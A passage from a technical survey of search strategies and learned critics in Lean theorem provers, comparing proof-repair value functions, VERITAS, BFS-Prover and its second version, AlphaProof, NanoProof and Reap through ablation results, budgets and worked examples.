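By 2026 many provers wrote whole proofs, so they had no queue of intermediate states to rank, but they still had to select which failed proofs to repair. Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, trained two whole-proof generators, Kimina-Prover with 8 billion parameters and Goedel-Prover-V2 with 32 billion, to correct a failed proof using Lean's error messages.

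Their search tree has the problem at its root and a failed proof at every other node. Expanding the root means writing a proof from scratch, and expanding a failed proof means repairing it. Each repair uses only the latest version and its errors, not the full history, so the model's input stays short.

A value function scores the nodes. It starts from the same model as the prover, with an added layer that outputs a number, and learns from two kinds of preference:

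- On a chain of repairs that ended in a correct proof, later versions are better than earlier ones.
- The root is better than any failed proof that lies outside a successful chain.

The preference for the root trains the value function to predict when it is better to abandon a proof and start again. However, an abandoned proof might have needed only one more repair. The search reduces this risk by choosing nodes at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{V}$, so even a low-scoring node has some chance of selection. If the root scores 0 and the only failed proof scores 1, the search repairs the proof 73% of the time and starts again 27% of the time.

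In the ablation, Li, Tian and Wang kept the repair model but chose nodes uniformly at random. PutnamBench contains 660 university competition problems, and MathOlympiadBench contains 360 olympiad problems.

| Prover and benchmark | Original prover | Repair, random choice | Repair, value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina, miniF2F test | 77.5% | 81.2% | 82.0% |
| Kimina, PutnamBench | 10 problems | 21 | 25 |
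| Goedel, miniF2F test | 84.4% | 84.4% | 86.9% |
| Goedel, MathOlympiadBench | 14.7% | 30.3% | 34.4% |
| Goedel, PutnamBench | 41 problems | 104 | 110 |

Each system generated 64 proofs per problem, or 256 on PutnamBench. Most of the improvement came from learning to repair proofs. On PutnamBench, this added 63 problems to Goedel's total even with random choice, and the value function added another 6. The value function helped more on the 38 miniF2F problems that the original Goedel prover couldn't solve in 64 attempts. The search solved 7 of them with random choice and 10 with the value function. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises, Kimina solved one problem fewer with the value function. But the value function takes less than 0.1% of the running time.

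### A general model as the critic

All of these critics needed thousands of labelled states. In *VERITAS*, Acharya, Liao and colleagues (2026) instead asked a general language model for an estimate, with no special training. They tested two inexpensive models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and used the same model to write and score the proofs.

VERITAS first samples five whole proofs. If all five fail, it keeps the steps before each error, confirms them in Lean, and stores them as verified partial proofs. The critic estimates the probability that the model can complete each partial proof in a few steps. It also estimates whether the theorem is worth pursuing. Theorems with an estimate below 0.1 get 2 expansions, and the others get up to 10.

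Starting from the root, the search compares expanding the current state $s$ again with moving to one of its children $s'$. The two options score

$$V(s) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n_s+1)}{1+e_s}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad V(s') + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n_s+1)}{1+n_{s'}}},$$

where $V$ is the critic's estimate, $n$ counts visits, $e_s$ counts earlier expansions of $s$, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. The search moves down while a child scores higher and otherwise expands the current state. As in HTPS, the bonus shrinks with use, so the search eventually tries a child even if the critic rates it poorly.

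The full system solved 212 of the 244 miniF2F test problems with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 202 with GPT-6 Luna. The five initial samples alone had solved 175 and 149.

| Version | Haiku: solved | Haiku: search cost | Luna: solved | Luna: search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 212 | $0.77 | 202 | $1.36 |
| Without the critic | 213 | $1.08 | 207 | $1.72 |
| Without Lean's error messages | 208 | $0.63 | 197 | $1.54 |

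Removing the critic increased the number of problems solved by one with Haiku and by five with Luna. The difference for Haiku is within the variation between runs, but three full runs with Luna solved 202, 203 and 204 problems, so the critic probably prevents Luna from finding a few proofs. It also avoids a lot of unproductive work, since the search phase cost 41% more without it for Haiku and 26% more for Luna.

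The estimates reflect difficulty to some extent. Across the two models, VERITAS solved 3 of the 52 theorems rated below 0.1 and 60 of the 84 rated higher. It gave low-rated theorems a smaller budget, which exaggerates this contrast, but other methods that spent their full budget on the same theorems did hardly any better, solving at most two with either model.

Acharya and colleagues removed the budget decision and the ranking of partial proofs together, so the ablation can't show whether the ranking helped. There was little opportunity for the ranking to help, because the trees held only 5.2 partial proofs on average with Haiku and 3.1 with Luna, and about 70% of the proofs found in the search phase came by the end of the first expansion.

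## BFS-Prover: best-first search without a learned critic

VERITAS solved about as many problems without its critic as with it, but its search trees were tiny. BFS-Prover, a 7-billion-parameter Lean step prover from ByteDance, also casts doubt on whether a critic helps, this time in searches with hundreds of expansions. It ranks proof states by log-probability, much as GPT-f first did in 2020.

In *BFS-Prover*, Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025) asked whether best-first search with a good enough policy could compete with value functions and Monte Carlo tree search. They conclude that their result "challenges the perceived necessity of complex tree search methods". In its announcement of the model, *New SOTA in Formal Mathematical Reasoning! BFS-Prover Model Now Open Sourced*, ByteDance Seed makes the stronger claim that the result proves for the first time that a simple best-first search can outperform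 those methods.

### Two objections to plain best-first search

One objection is that best-first search explores too little, because it samples tactics for a state once and, unlike Monte Carlo tree search, never returns to it. A state with a low score may also stay in the queue until the budget runs out.

The other objection, which Lample and colleagues raised, is that the ranking penalises long proofs. In a proof of ten tactics, each with a probability of 0.7, the state before the last tactic scores 9 × log 0.7 = −3.21. The search will therefore expand it only after every waiting state reached from the theorem by a single tactic with a probability above 4%. Most of those states are probably worse choices.

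BFS-Prover addresses the first objection by running many separate searches per problem, 2,048 in its main test. The results below call these searches passes. Each expansion sampled only two tactics, at a temperature of 1.1, which flattens the model's distribution slightly and makes the searches differ more. Suppose the proof has to start with a tactic that has a 1% chance of being drawn in each sample. One search has about a 2% chance of finding that tactic, but about 41 of the 2,048 searches will find it.

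Restarting works much less well if a proof needs several unlikely tactics. If it needs three, each with a 2% chance of being sampled when needed, a search finds all three about once in 125,000 tries. A search that kept its progress and resampled from a promising state would have a better chance.

### Dividing by a power of the length

To address the second objection, BFS-Prover divides a path's total log-probability by $L^{\alpha}$, where $L$ is the number of tactics in the path. Setting α = 0 gives GPT-f's total, and α = 1 gives the average per tactic, which the seL4 prover later used. BFS-Prover's main setting is α = 0.5.

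In the earlier example, one goal took three tactics to reach, each with probability 0.5, and another took a single tactic with probability 0.2. The deeper goal ranks higher when α is above about 0.23.

| α | Goal after three tactics | Goal after one tactic | Next tactic raises the deeper goal's score if its probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.08 | −1.61 | never |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −1.61 | 0.72 |
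| 1 | −0.69 | −1.61 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.23 | −1.61 | 0.20 |

The last column shows how strongly each setting encourages the search to continue down the same path. With α = 0, adding a tactic can never improve the score. With α = 0.5, adding a tactic improves the score if the model gives it a fairly high probability, so the search stays on a path while the probabilities are high and returns to other branches when they drop.

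Length normalisation doesn't help the search detect a dead end. In the induction example, `apply le_of_lt` had a probability of 0.3 and `induction k` had 0.2. Both are one tactic long, so the search still expands the unprovable inequality first for every α. It may also spend longer exploring the states below that inequality. If the next tactic has a probability of 0.4, the resulting state scores −2.12 under GPT-f's rule and is expanded after the induction, which scores −1.61. With α = 0.5, the state scores −1.50 and is expanded before the induction.

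### Leaving out problems the model finds easy

BFS-Prover learned through ten rounds of expert iteration. In each round, the prover first tries the problems with beam search, which generates the model's most probable tactics. It leaves the problems it solves this way out of that round's training data, which would otherwise fill with easy proofs. It then samples tactics at random for the remaining problems and trains on the proofs it finds.

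This kind of training can leave a model using only a few tactics that often work. The lengths of BFS-Prover's tactics suggest that this didn't happen. Over the ten rounds, the share of tactics with at most 10 tokens fell by about 2.3%, longer tactics became slightly more common, and lengths still varied widely.

### Learning from tactics that Lean rejects

Expert iteration uses only successful proofs, although a search also produces many tactics that Lean rejects. BFS-Prover uses these rejected tactics in a final training step, direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each example contains a state $s$, a tactic $a^+$ that worked there and a tactic $a^-$ that caused an error. Lean labels the tactics, so the step needs no human judgement.

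Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the policy before this step and $\pi_\theta$ the policy in training. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The loss falls when the working tactic gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant β controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. Pairwise critics use the same loss, but with the critic's score $V$ in place of β times the logarithm of the ratio between a tactic's current and starting probabilities. The policy learns the preference directly, so the search needs no second model.

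For the original goal in the induction example, `induction k` works and Lean rejects `exact h`. Suppose training raises the probability of `induction k` from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowers that of `exact h` from 0.4 to 0.2. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, and their logarithms differ by log 3. With β = 1, σ(log 3) = 0.75, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.29.

Avoiding errors matters more when each expansion samples only two tactics. About 75% of ReProver's tactics failed in the 3D-Prover experiments. If failures were independent, both samples would fail 56% of the time at that rate, ending the branch. Lowering the failure rate to 50% would reduce this to 25%.

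But compiler errors give the model no training signal about tactics such as `apply le_of_lt`, which Lean runs without an error. A critic trained on whole searches can learn that such a tactic rarely leads to a proof.

### The comparison with critic-guided provers

The three provers below spread their tactic budgets very differently. The fourth column multiplies each budget out.

| Prover | Learned critic | Budget | Tactics per problem | miniF2F test |
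|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFS-Prover | no | 2,048 × 2 × 600 | 2.46 million | 70.83% ± 0.89 |
| HunyuanProver | yes | 600 × 8 × 400 | 1.92 million | 68.4% |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | yes | 256 × 32 × 600 | 4.92 million | 65.9% |

BFS-Prover solved about six more problems than HunyuanProver with 28% more tactics, and about twelve more than InternLM2.5-StepProver with half as many.

The table leaves out calls to the critic. If a critic evaluates one new state for every tactic, HunyuanProver's total doubles to 3.84 million calls. InternLM2.5-StepProver's rises to 7.37 million, since the critic guided only half of its attempts. These totals overstate the extra compute, because a critic can score a state in one pass through the network, while a policy needs a pass for every token it generates. InternLM's critic is also only about a quarter the size of its policy.

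BFS-Prover's results at smaller budgets allow a stronger comparison. They also show the effect of the preference step, since the versions with and without it used the same search settings.

| Passes | Tactics per problem | Without preference training | With preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 77,000 | 64.6% | 65.0% |
| 128 | 154,000 | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| 256 | 307,000 | 67.2% | 67.7% |
| 512 | 614,000 | 68.2% | 68.7% |
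| 1,024 | 1.23 million | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| 2,048 | 2.46 million | 70.4% | 70.8% |

A larger search budget doesn't explain BFS-Prover's lead. With 512 passes, it slightly exceeded HunyuanProver's result while sampling a third as many tactics, and with 128 passes, it exceeded InternLM2.5-StepProver's result while sampling 1/32 as many.

Increasing the number of passes from 64 to 2,048 raised the result from 64.98% to 70.83%. Each doubling of computation added about 1.2 points, or roughly three more problems. If the trend continued, another five points would take more than 30,000 passes per problem.

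### Why this doesn't settle whether critics help

The provers in the comparison differ in whether they use a critic, but they also differ greatly in other ways, including their base models, training problems and search settings. Without a critic, InternLM2.5-StepProver's best-first search solved 59.4% of the problems with 256 attempts, while BFS-Prover solved 65.0% with 64 attempts. Both ranked states by log-probability, so most of this gap probably comes from the policies, though length normalisation may also have contributed.

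Critics do better in experiments that keep the policy fixed. Two versions of HunyuanProver solved 7 and 9 more problems, respectively, with a distance critic than with policy confidence. However, policy confidence is a weak baseline because it scores only the latest tactic. Li and colleagues introduced it so they could start searching before they had enough data to train a critic. The distance critic might have had a smaller advantage over BFS-Prover's normalised path score.

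A later critic-guided prover also did better than BFS-Prover with fewer tactics. Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search*, list MPS-Prover at 72.54% with a budget that multiplies out to 1.64 million tactics. MPS-Prover also has a different policy, so this comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect either, but it weakens the claim that plain best-first search is better than critic-guided search.

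BFS-Prover shows that a prover could reach the best result of its time without a critic. This is useful because a critic is another model to train and run. A critic might still improve the results, though. Running BFS-Prover's policy with and without one on an equal budget would settle the question, but no one has done this yet.

The benefit of the three new components is also uncertain. The preference step added 0.45 percentage points at 2,048 passes, or about one problem out of 244. It helped at every budget, so the effect may be real, but it is small. This agrees with the 3D-Prover experiments, where fewer failing tactics didn't clearly lead to more proofs.

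Length normalisation is harder to judge. The preference experiment used α = 0.5 throughout. BFS-Prover's highest score, 72.95%, combines searches with α = 0, 0.5 and 1 and counts a problem as solved if any of them found a proof. The score benefits from the extra searches and their variety, so it doesn't show which value works best. The abstract of the version published by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) lists length normalisation as one of three innovations, but gives only the combined score.

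### BFS-Prover-V2: choosing what to learn from

The second version, released in September 2025, still has no critic. Xin and colleagues focused instead on the problem that expert iteration stops producing improvements after a while.

Training started from the first BFS-Prover and used about 3 million formal statements. Many came from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition problems, which general-purpose models translated into Lean with the help of compiler errors. Each round of expert iteration ran about ten million searches. Each pair of state and tactic received a reward of 1 if it was part of a successful proof and 0 otherwise, and the model trained on a selection of the successful steps. These rounds used ordinary fine-tuning without the DPO step.

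The first version filtered whole problems, but an otherwise hard proof can still contain many trivial steps. V2 therefore filters individual tactics according to their negative log-probability, which the paper calls perplexity. The values form a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and the filter removes both ends:

- Very probable tactics are steps the model already knows, such as a basic simplification. More practice on them adds little and can reduce the variety of its proofs.
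- Very improbable tactics were often clumsy when the researchers examined examples. A typical one calls a powerful tactic with many unnecessary arguments where a simple one would do.

The second rule could also remove an unusual idea that made a proof possible. Xin and colleagues found that the least probable steps were often not such ideas, but this does not mean that none were. A rare good step may be what a stuck model needs.

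Filtering delays the plateau but doesn't prevent it. When results stop improving, V2 uses its best model to solve all the earlier problems again, which often produces shorter and more direct proofs. It filters the tactics in these proofs more strictly than usual, throws away the old training data, and trains a new model from a general pretrained checkpoint. The new model does worse on miniF2F at first, but overtakes the old one after more rounds of search and training.

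Polu and colleagues restarted from the same initial model in every round. BFS-Prover-V2 usually continues from its latest model and restarts only after a plateau or when a round produces a very large amount of new data. Solving the old problems again helps in a similar way to HTPS's training on minimal proofs, because the new model doesn't learn the unnecessary steps in the old model's proofs.

V2 also changed the search, sampling three tactics per expansion at a temperature of 1.3 and setting α to 2, outside the range of 0 to 1 used in the first version. With α = 2, a path whose tactics all have probability $p$ scores $(\log p)/L$, which rises toward zero with every step. The search therefore tends to continue down its current path, and most of the exploration has to come from starting new searches. This makes it closer to Lean-STaR's independent attempts than to GPT-f's broad queue, although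 it can still backtrack when a path ends.

### A planner that proposes lemmas

For hard problems, V2 adds a second model that never writes tactics. This planner, Gemini 2.5 Pro in the reported experiments, reads the theorem and writes a list of intermediate lemmas as Lean `have` statements, without proofs. The prover then works through the list:

1. Several copies of the prover search for a proof of the first lemma, all at the same time.
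2. When one copy succeeds, the others stop. The lemma becomes a hypothesis that later proofs can use.
3. The copies move on to the next lemma, and finally to the theorem.
4. If they run out of budget on a lemma, the planner receives the theorem and the lemmas proved so far, and writes a new plan.

A shared cache stores the plan, the status of each lemma and any proofs found. The copies could work on different lemmas in parallel, but work on later lemmas would be wasted if an earlier failure changed the plan. Nothing tests a lemma for counterexamples before the search starts, so the search uses the full budget for a false lemma before reporting the failure to the planner.

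Saving proved lemmas addresses the weakness of restarting. The proof in the earlier example needs three unlikely tactics, each with a 2% chance of turning up in a search. It takes about 125,000 searches on average to find all three in the same one. If the planner's lemmas separate the tactics, each takes about 50 searches, for a total of about 150. The lemmas also have shorter proofs, so a ranking that penalises depth is less of a problem. These gains depend on the planner choosing lemmas that are true, useful and easier to prove than the theorem.

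Xin and colleagues illustrate replanning with a problem from the 1969 International Mathematical Olympiad. It defines

$$y(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{\cos(a_i + x)}{2^i}$$

and asks for a proof that if $y(m) = y(n) = 0$, then $m - n$ is a multiple of π. The plan was to expand the cosines and collect terms, which gives $y(x) = A\cos x - B\sin x$. The numbers $A$ and $B$ can't both be zero. As a complex number, $A + Bi$ is a sum whose first term has length 1, and the lengths of the others add up to less than 1. So $y$ should be a single cosine wave, $R\cos(x + \varphi)$ with $R > 0$, whose zeros are multiples of π apart.

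The prover failed to prove the lemma that $y$ is such a wave in 7,200 attempts. The planner then inserted three smaller lemmas, which write $A$ and $B$ as $R\cos\varphi$ and $R\sin\varphi$, substitute these into $y$, and combine the result into one cosine. With them, the prover completed the proof in 800 attempts. The smaller lemmas helped by spelling out steps of the same mathematical idea that a textbook might put on one line.

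### How much each part of V2 contributed

The two versions, and V2 with and without its planner, reached these results:

| Prover | miniF2F test | Problems solved | ProofNet test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFS-Prover, 7 billion parameters | 72.95% | 178 | not reported |
| V2, 7 billion | 82.4% | 201 | not reported |
| V2, 32 billion | 86.1% | 210 | 41.4% |
| V2, 32 billion, with planner | 95.08% | 232 | not reported |

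All these scores combine several sets of searches. The paper doesn't give V2's total number of tactics, so V2 can't be included in the earlier budget comparison.

At the same model size and still without a critic, V2 solved 23 more problems than the first version. This gain is more than twice what the distance critic added to HunyuanProver, which supports the view that improving the policy helps more than improving the ranking. But V2 also searched with different settings and an unknown budget, and no experiment separates the effect of the larger problem collection from the effects of the filter and the retraining. The plot of results over time rises after each retraining, but each one combines new proofs, stricter filtering and a fresh model, so the plot can't show which of them caused the rise.

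The planner added another 22 problems, the largest gain from any single component in the table. The planner is Gemini 2.5 Pro, a powerful general model, so some of the gain could come from its mathematical knowledge rather than from dividing the work. The paper doesn't report how many problems Gemini could solve by writing Lean proofs itself. Xin and colleagues say that other general models perform comparably as planners with suitable prompts, but give no scores for them. The evidence for replanning is the single Olympiad problem.

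ProofNet's undergraduate exercises rely more on Mathlib than competition problems do. V2 scored 41.4% on ProofNet without the planner. The abstract reports this result alongside the 95.08%, which V2 achieved with the planner.

### Short proofs from feedback at every step

Generating one tactic at a time can produce much shorter proofs than writing the whole proof at once. In one contest problem, a function on the integers is defined by f(n) = n − 3 for n ≥ 1000 and f(n) = f(f(n + 5)) otherwise, and the task is to prove that f(84) = 997. BFS-Prover-V2 proved it with a single tactic, `simp [h₁, h₀]`, which applies the two rules repeatedly until the goal is proved. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a whole-proof generator, worked out the intermediate values in more than 2,000 lines.

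A step prover can try `simp`, find immediately that it closes the goal, and stop. A whole-proof generator lacks that feedback, which may lead it to write out every calculation. Xin and colleagues concede that people find their prover's longer proofs hard to follow, because the proofs are sequences of small manipulations with little visible structure.

The tactic model can also suggest tactics to people writing Lean, without any search. ByteDance Seed's model card, *BFS-Prover-V2*, shows that the smaller model's only input is a proof state followed by a marker that prompts for a tactic. Its example is the 1964 Olympiad inequality that Polu and colleagues' prover solved only after training on their full curriculum. The model outputs essentially the same `nlinarith` call as that prover, without the redundant hint.

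## AlphaProof: tree search with large-scale reinforcement learning

Unlike BFS-Prover, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses a critic, returns to earlier proof states to try new tactics, and keeps training while it works on a hard problem. In July 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in November 2025 as *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

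In late 2026 two groups released small open provers, NanoProof and Reap, whose searches follow AlphaProof's. Their papers state the search rules in detail, and their results suggest how much of the design works on a modest budget.

### Eighty million statements from a million problems

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning algorithm and trains the model on the proofs its searches find. According to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on an account by the developer Julian Schrittwieser, the network has an encoder and a decoder. In such a network, the encoder reads the input and the decoder writes the output one token at a time.

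This training needs far more statements than people have written in Lean. Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate about one million informal problems into Lean (*AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024). Nature Asia (2025) reports that this produced 80 million formal statements, or about 80 for each original problem.

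Some translations will be wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a formal statement. If AlphaProof proves it, the proof is valid and the model can learn from it, even though the proof doesn't solve the original problem.

Many mistranslations are false, for instance because the translator dropped a hypothesis. AlphaProof looks for disproofs (proofs of the negation) as well as proofs, so it doesn't waste every attempt on a false statement. The kernel checks a disproof like any other proof, so disproofs can also serve as training data. The search for a disproof can use any tactic, whereas QuickCheck, which the seL4 prover used to find counterexamples, is limited to values that a program can test.

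Disproofs also help with problems that ask for an answer. The first problem of the 2024 Olympiad asks for all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down. A Lean statement of the problem has to include an answer before it can be proved, so AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each candidate answer. The correct answer is "all even integers". The candidate "all integers" fails because the sum is 3 when α = 1 and n = 2.

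### A value that measures depth

HTPS estimates the chance of proving a goal, whereas AlphaProof's value estimates how much of the proof is left. Kripner and Straka's NanoProof, which closely follows AlphaProof's search, defines the reward for a finished proof as −d, where d is the depth of the proof tree. Its critic predicts the same quantity for the part of the tree below the current state.

The induction proof from the first section uses four tactics but has a depth of 3, because its two cases lie side by side:

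```
original goal      −3     induction k
├── base case      −1     exact h
└── step case      −2     rw nat.succ_le_succ_iff, then exact k_ih
```

When a tactic leaves several goals, the search passes back the value of the hardest one, minus 1 for the tactic itself. Here, the step case is harder, with a value of −2, so the original goal gets −3.

This puts little penalty on branching. Suppose one tactic splits a goal into ten cases that take two more tactics each, and another begins a four-tactic proof with no branches. The first proof has 21 tactics and a depth of 3, while the second has 4 tactics and a depth of 4, so the search favors the first. That is sensible if many machines work on the cases in parallel. But depth doesn't reflect the risk that one of the ten cases will fail, which HTPS's product includes, or the total work, which LEVER's sum includes.

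The search also uses different rules for choosing among tactics and among subgoals. In *Reap*'s version of the formula, a tactic's score is $\gamma^{k}$ plus an exploration bonus like the one in HTPS, where $k$ is the estimated remaining cost after the tactic and $\gamma = 0.99$. The search therefore favours tactics with a lower estimated cost, since $\gamma^{k}$ is 0.95 for five remaining steps and 0.82 for twenty. Among the subgoals that a tactic leaves, it favours the hardest one still open, because that subgoal is the most likely to make the tactic useless.

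### New tactics for old states

GPT-f and BFS-Prover sample tactics for a state only once per search. AlphaProof instead uses progressive sampling, which requests more tactics for a state as the search keeps returning to it. In the form given by *Reap*, the search samples a new batch when

$$M(s) \le C\,N(s)^{\alpha},$$

where $N(s)$ counts visits to state $s$ and $M(s)$ counts how often the model has evaluated it. Reap uses $C = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, with six tactics per batch. A state therefore gets its second batch after about 150 visits and its third after about 470. Most states never get a second batch, but the original theorem, which every pass visits, gets several.

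Progressive sampling keeps the existing tree, including any subgoals already proved, whereas BFS-Prover's restarts discard it.

### Learning from variants of one problem

If every search on a hard problem fails, the model has nothing to learn from it. AlphaProof's remedy is to train on easier versions of that same problem, a method called test-time reinforcement learning:

1. Generate many variants of the problem.
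2. Search for proofs or disproofs of the variants.
3. Train the model on the proofs it finds.
4. Return to the original problem with the updated model, and repeat until it has a solution.

According to Rute (2024), Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind gave examples of variants of a statement in a podcast interview. AlphaProof might first try to prove the statement only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some bound.

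The Olympiad problem about α shows why this could work. In the variant where α is an integer, rounding has no effect and the sum is αn(n + 1)/2. Taking n = 2 then shows that α must be even, and any even α works. Finding this short proof gives practice in steps that the full problem also needs, such as simplifying the sum and choosing a useful n. The full problem adds the difficulty of ruling out every α that isn't an integer. It is not known whether AlphaProof tried this variant.

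The variants form a curriculum like the one Polu and colleagues assembled, but AlphaProof builds it around a single problem, after seeing it. Unlike a longer search, training on these variants changes the model, which may then propose tactics that were extremely improbable before. Variants can also mislead the model. For example, a proof for even numbers may depend on a trick that is useless in the general case, and a model that has trained on the trick thousands of times will keep proposing it.

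### Three problems at the 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind entered two systems in the 2024 contest. AlphaGeometry 2 handles only geometry, combining a language model with a fast symbolic engine, and has nothing to do with tactic search in Lean. The two together scored 28 of 42 points:

| Problems | Solved by | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Two algebra, one number theory | AlphaProof | 21 |
| One geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 7 |
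| Two combinatorics | neither | 0 |

Google DeepMind calls this a silver-medal standard. A gold medal required 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. One of the three problems AlphaProof solved was the hardest in the contest, and only five contestants solved it. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, marked the solutions under the contest's rules.

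The systems did not work under contest conditions. People translated all six problems into formal language by hand, which avoided translation errors that are tolerable in training but would have invalidated a solution here. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas the systems took up to three days on some problems. They solved one within minutes, presumably the geometry problem, which took AlphaGeometry 2 19 seconds once it had the formal version. The score shows what AlphaProof could prove with a correct formal statement and plenty of time, but not that it would have won a medal under contest conditions.

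Opinions differed on how inventive the proofs were. Gowers was impressed that the program had found a non-obvious construction, which he said went well beyond what he had thought possible at the time. Lemmata's *alphaproof and the imo* argued that such systems grind out fairly straightforward solutions and that the problems AlphaProof missed were the ones needing more creativity. Two unsolved problems are weak evidence for this, especially since both were in combinatorics and a weakness in that field would explain the failures equally well. The next section describes later provers that did better at the Olympiad.

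### Where the compute went

Kripner and Straka add up the compute that Hubert and colleagues reported, measuring it in TPU-days (days of work by a single TPU, Google's machine-learning processor). They assume that each of miniF2F's 244 test problems receives the full 500 TPU-days of test-time training.

| Stage | TPU-days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10 | under 0.1% |
| Translating problems into Lean | 100,000 | 33% |
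| Main reinforcement learning | 80,000 | 26% |
| Test-time training, 500 per problem | 122,000 | 40% |

Translation used more compute than the main training, and the model's initial training used almost none by comparison. Test-time training on 160 problems would use as much compute as the main training run, so it makes sense only for problems that ordinary search can't solve. Many miniF2F problems are easy, so the figure in the last row is probably too high. The total is roughly 700 times what Kripner and Straka estimate for Evariste, the prover by Lample and colleagues.

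Test-time training also makes pass@k a poor measure of such a system. A conventional prover uses the same model for its 32nd attempt as for its first, but AlphaProof may have trained on thousands of related statements between the two.

### NanoProof: the same design with one billion parameters

NanoProof uses a single model with 1 billion parameters as both policy (or actor) and critic. A special token at the end of the input indicates whether the model should produce a tactic or a value. The values are depths from 1 to 64, and the critic's estimate is their average, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns.

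Kripner and Straka trained the model from scratch on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, then on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. Each step came with the depth of the proof below it, so the critic could learn from human proofs before the first search. Reinforcement learning then ran for 45 hours on four AMD MI250 accelerators, using about 97,000 statements that others had translated into Lean.

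A scheduler called the matchmaker selects which of these statements the prover attempts. After a few trial attempts at each statement, the matchmaker lowers the priority of those the prover has solved several times in a row and those it has never solved. Most of the compute therefore goes to statements the prover solves sometimes. AlphaProof uses a similar scheduler, and NanoProof adds a rule that also lowers the priority of any statement with a one-tactic proof, since no shorter proof exists.

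NanoProof simplifies each proof before training on it. It deletes a step, connects the later steps directly to the earlier state, and checks in Lean whether the proof still works. It repeats this until no more deletions succeed. In one run, this shortened 59% of the proofs with more than one tactic. For the identity x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i), the search had found a proof with 30 tactics, most of which rewrote the expression back and forth, and simplification reduced it to three. HTPS, by contrast, could only choose the shortest of the proofs its search had found.

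NanoProof solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems with 16 attempts of 512 search passes each. Evariste had reached 41.0%, and ABEL, a later version of Evariste for Lean 4, reached 41.3%. Kripner and Straka estimate that Evariste used about 90 times as much compute as NanoProof, ABEL about 7 times as much, and AlphaProof 63,000 times as much. The AlphaProof figure includes the compute used to translate problem statements, whereas NanoProof used statements that were already translated. Excluding translation, the ratio is still 42,000.

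Some of NanoProof's lead over Evariste may come from Lean, whose automated tactics have improved a lot since 2022. The symbolic prover ViaLean solved only two fewer problems than NanoProof. NanoProof's low cost is still useful because a university group can repeat the whole training run and change one part at a time, though Kripner and Straka lacked the compute for most such experiments. They also say that NanoProof isn't strong enough for Olympiad problems.

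### Reap: a small model with a larger helper

Reap runs the tree search as a tactic inside Lean. Its model, Reaper-1, has 1.7 billion parameters and starts from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a general pretrained model. A separate retriever with 8 billion parameters supplies eight library lemmas for each proof state, much as in ReProver. Although the retriever is larger than the prover, it accounts for only 8.6% of the time spent running models.

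Reinforcement learning ran in five stages on about 25,000 competition problems and took 60 A100 GPU-days. By Kripner and Straka's conversion rates, that is about six times the compute used for NanoProof's reinforcement learning. The number of search passes per attempt doubled with each stage, from 512 in the first to 8,192 in the last.

Reaper-1 solved 195 of the 244 miniF2F test problems, or 79.9%, with 32 attempts of up to 8,192 passes. The whole test took about three hours on 32 A100 GPUs and 800 CPU cores. It solved 21 of the 660 university competition problems in PutnamBench, which are much harder.

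Before reinforcement learning, the model already solved 62.3% of miniF2F, well above NanoProof's final score. Several differences between the two provers could explain the gap. Reaper-1 starts from a pretrained general model, whereas Kripner and Straka trained NanoProof from scratch. Reaper-1 also receives retrieved lemmas, makes twice as many attempts, and can write tactics of up to 1,024 tokens, compared with 24 for NanoProof.

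*Reap* also reports what happens when one part of the system changes:

| Version | miniF2F test problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 195 |
| All predicted values set to 0 | 193 |
| Rule-based lemma selector SineQuoNon instead of the neural retriever | 185 |
| Rule-based lemma selector MePo instead of the neural retriever | 165 |
| Before reinforcement learning | 152 |

Reinforcement learning led to 43 more problems being solved, and the critic's predictions added two. On the problems solved both with and without these predictions, the critic shortened the average proof only from 17.4 tactics to 16.5. This agrees with VERITAS and BFS-Prover, where a critic made little difference or wasn't necessary.

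However, the search still counts tactics when the predictions are 0, so it still takes the depth of each branch into account. The experiment therefore measures what the critic adds to that count. The model had also trained on proofs found with the critic's help, and removing the critic at the end doesn't undo that training. The effect may also be small because Reap, like LeanProgress, trains the critic only on states from successful proofs, which gives it no examples of dead ends.

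The comparison of lemma selectors may exaggerate the neural retriever's advantage, because Reaper-1 trained only with that retriever's suggestions. Even so, the choice between the two rule-based selectors mattered ten times as much as the critic.

Longer searches added little too:

| Search passes per attempt | Problems solved, 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| 512 | 188 |
| 1,024 | 191 |
| 2,048 | 194 |
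| 4,096 | 194 |
| 8,192 | 195 |

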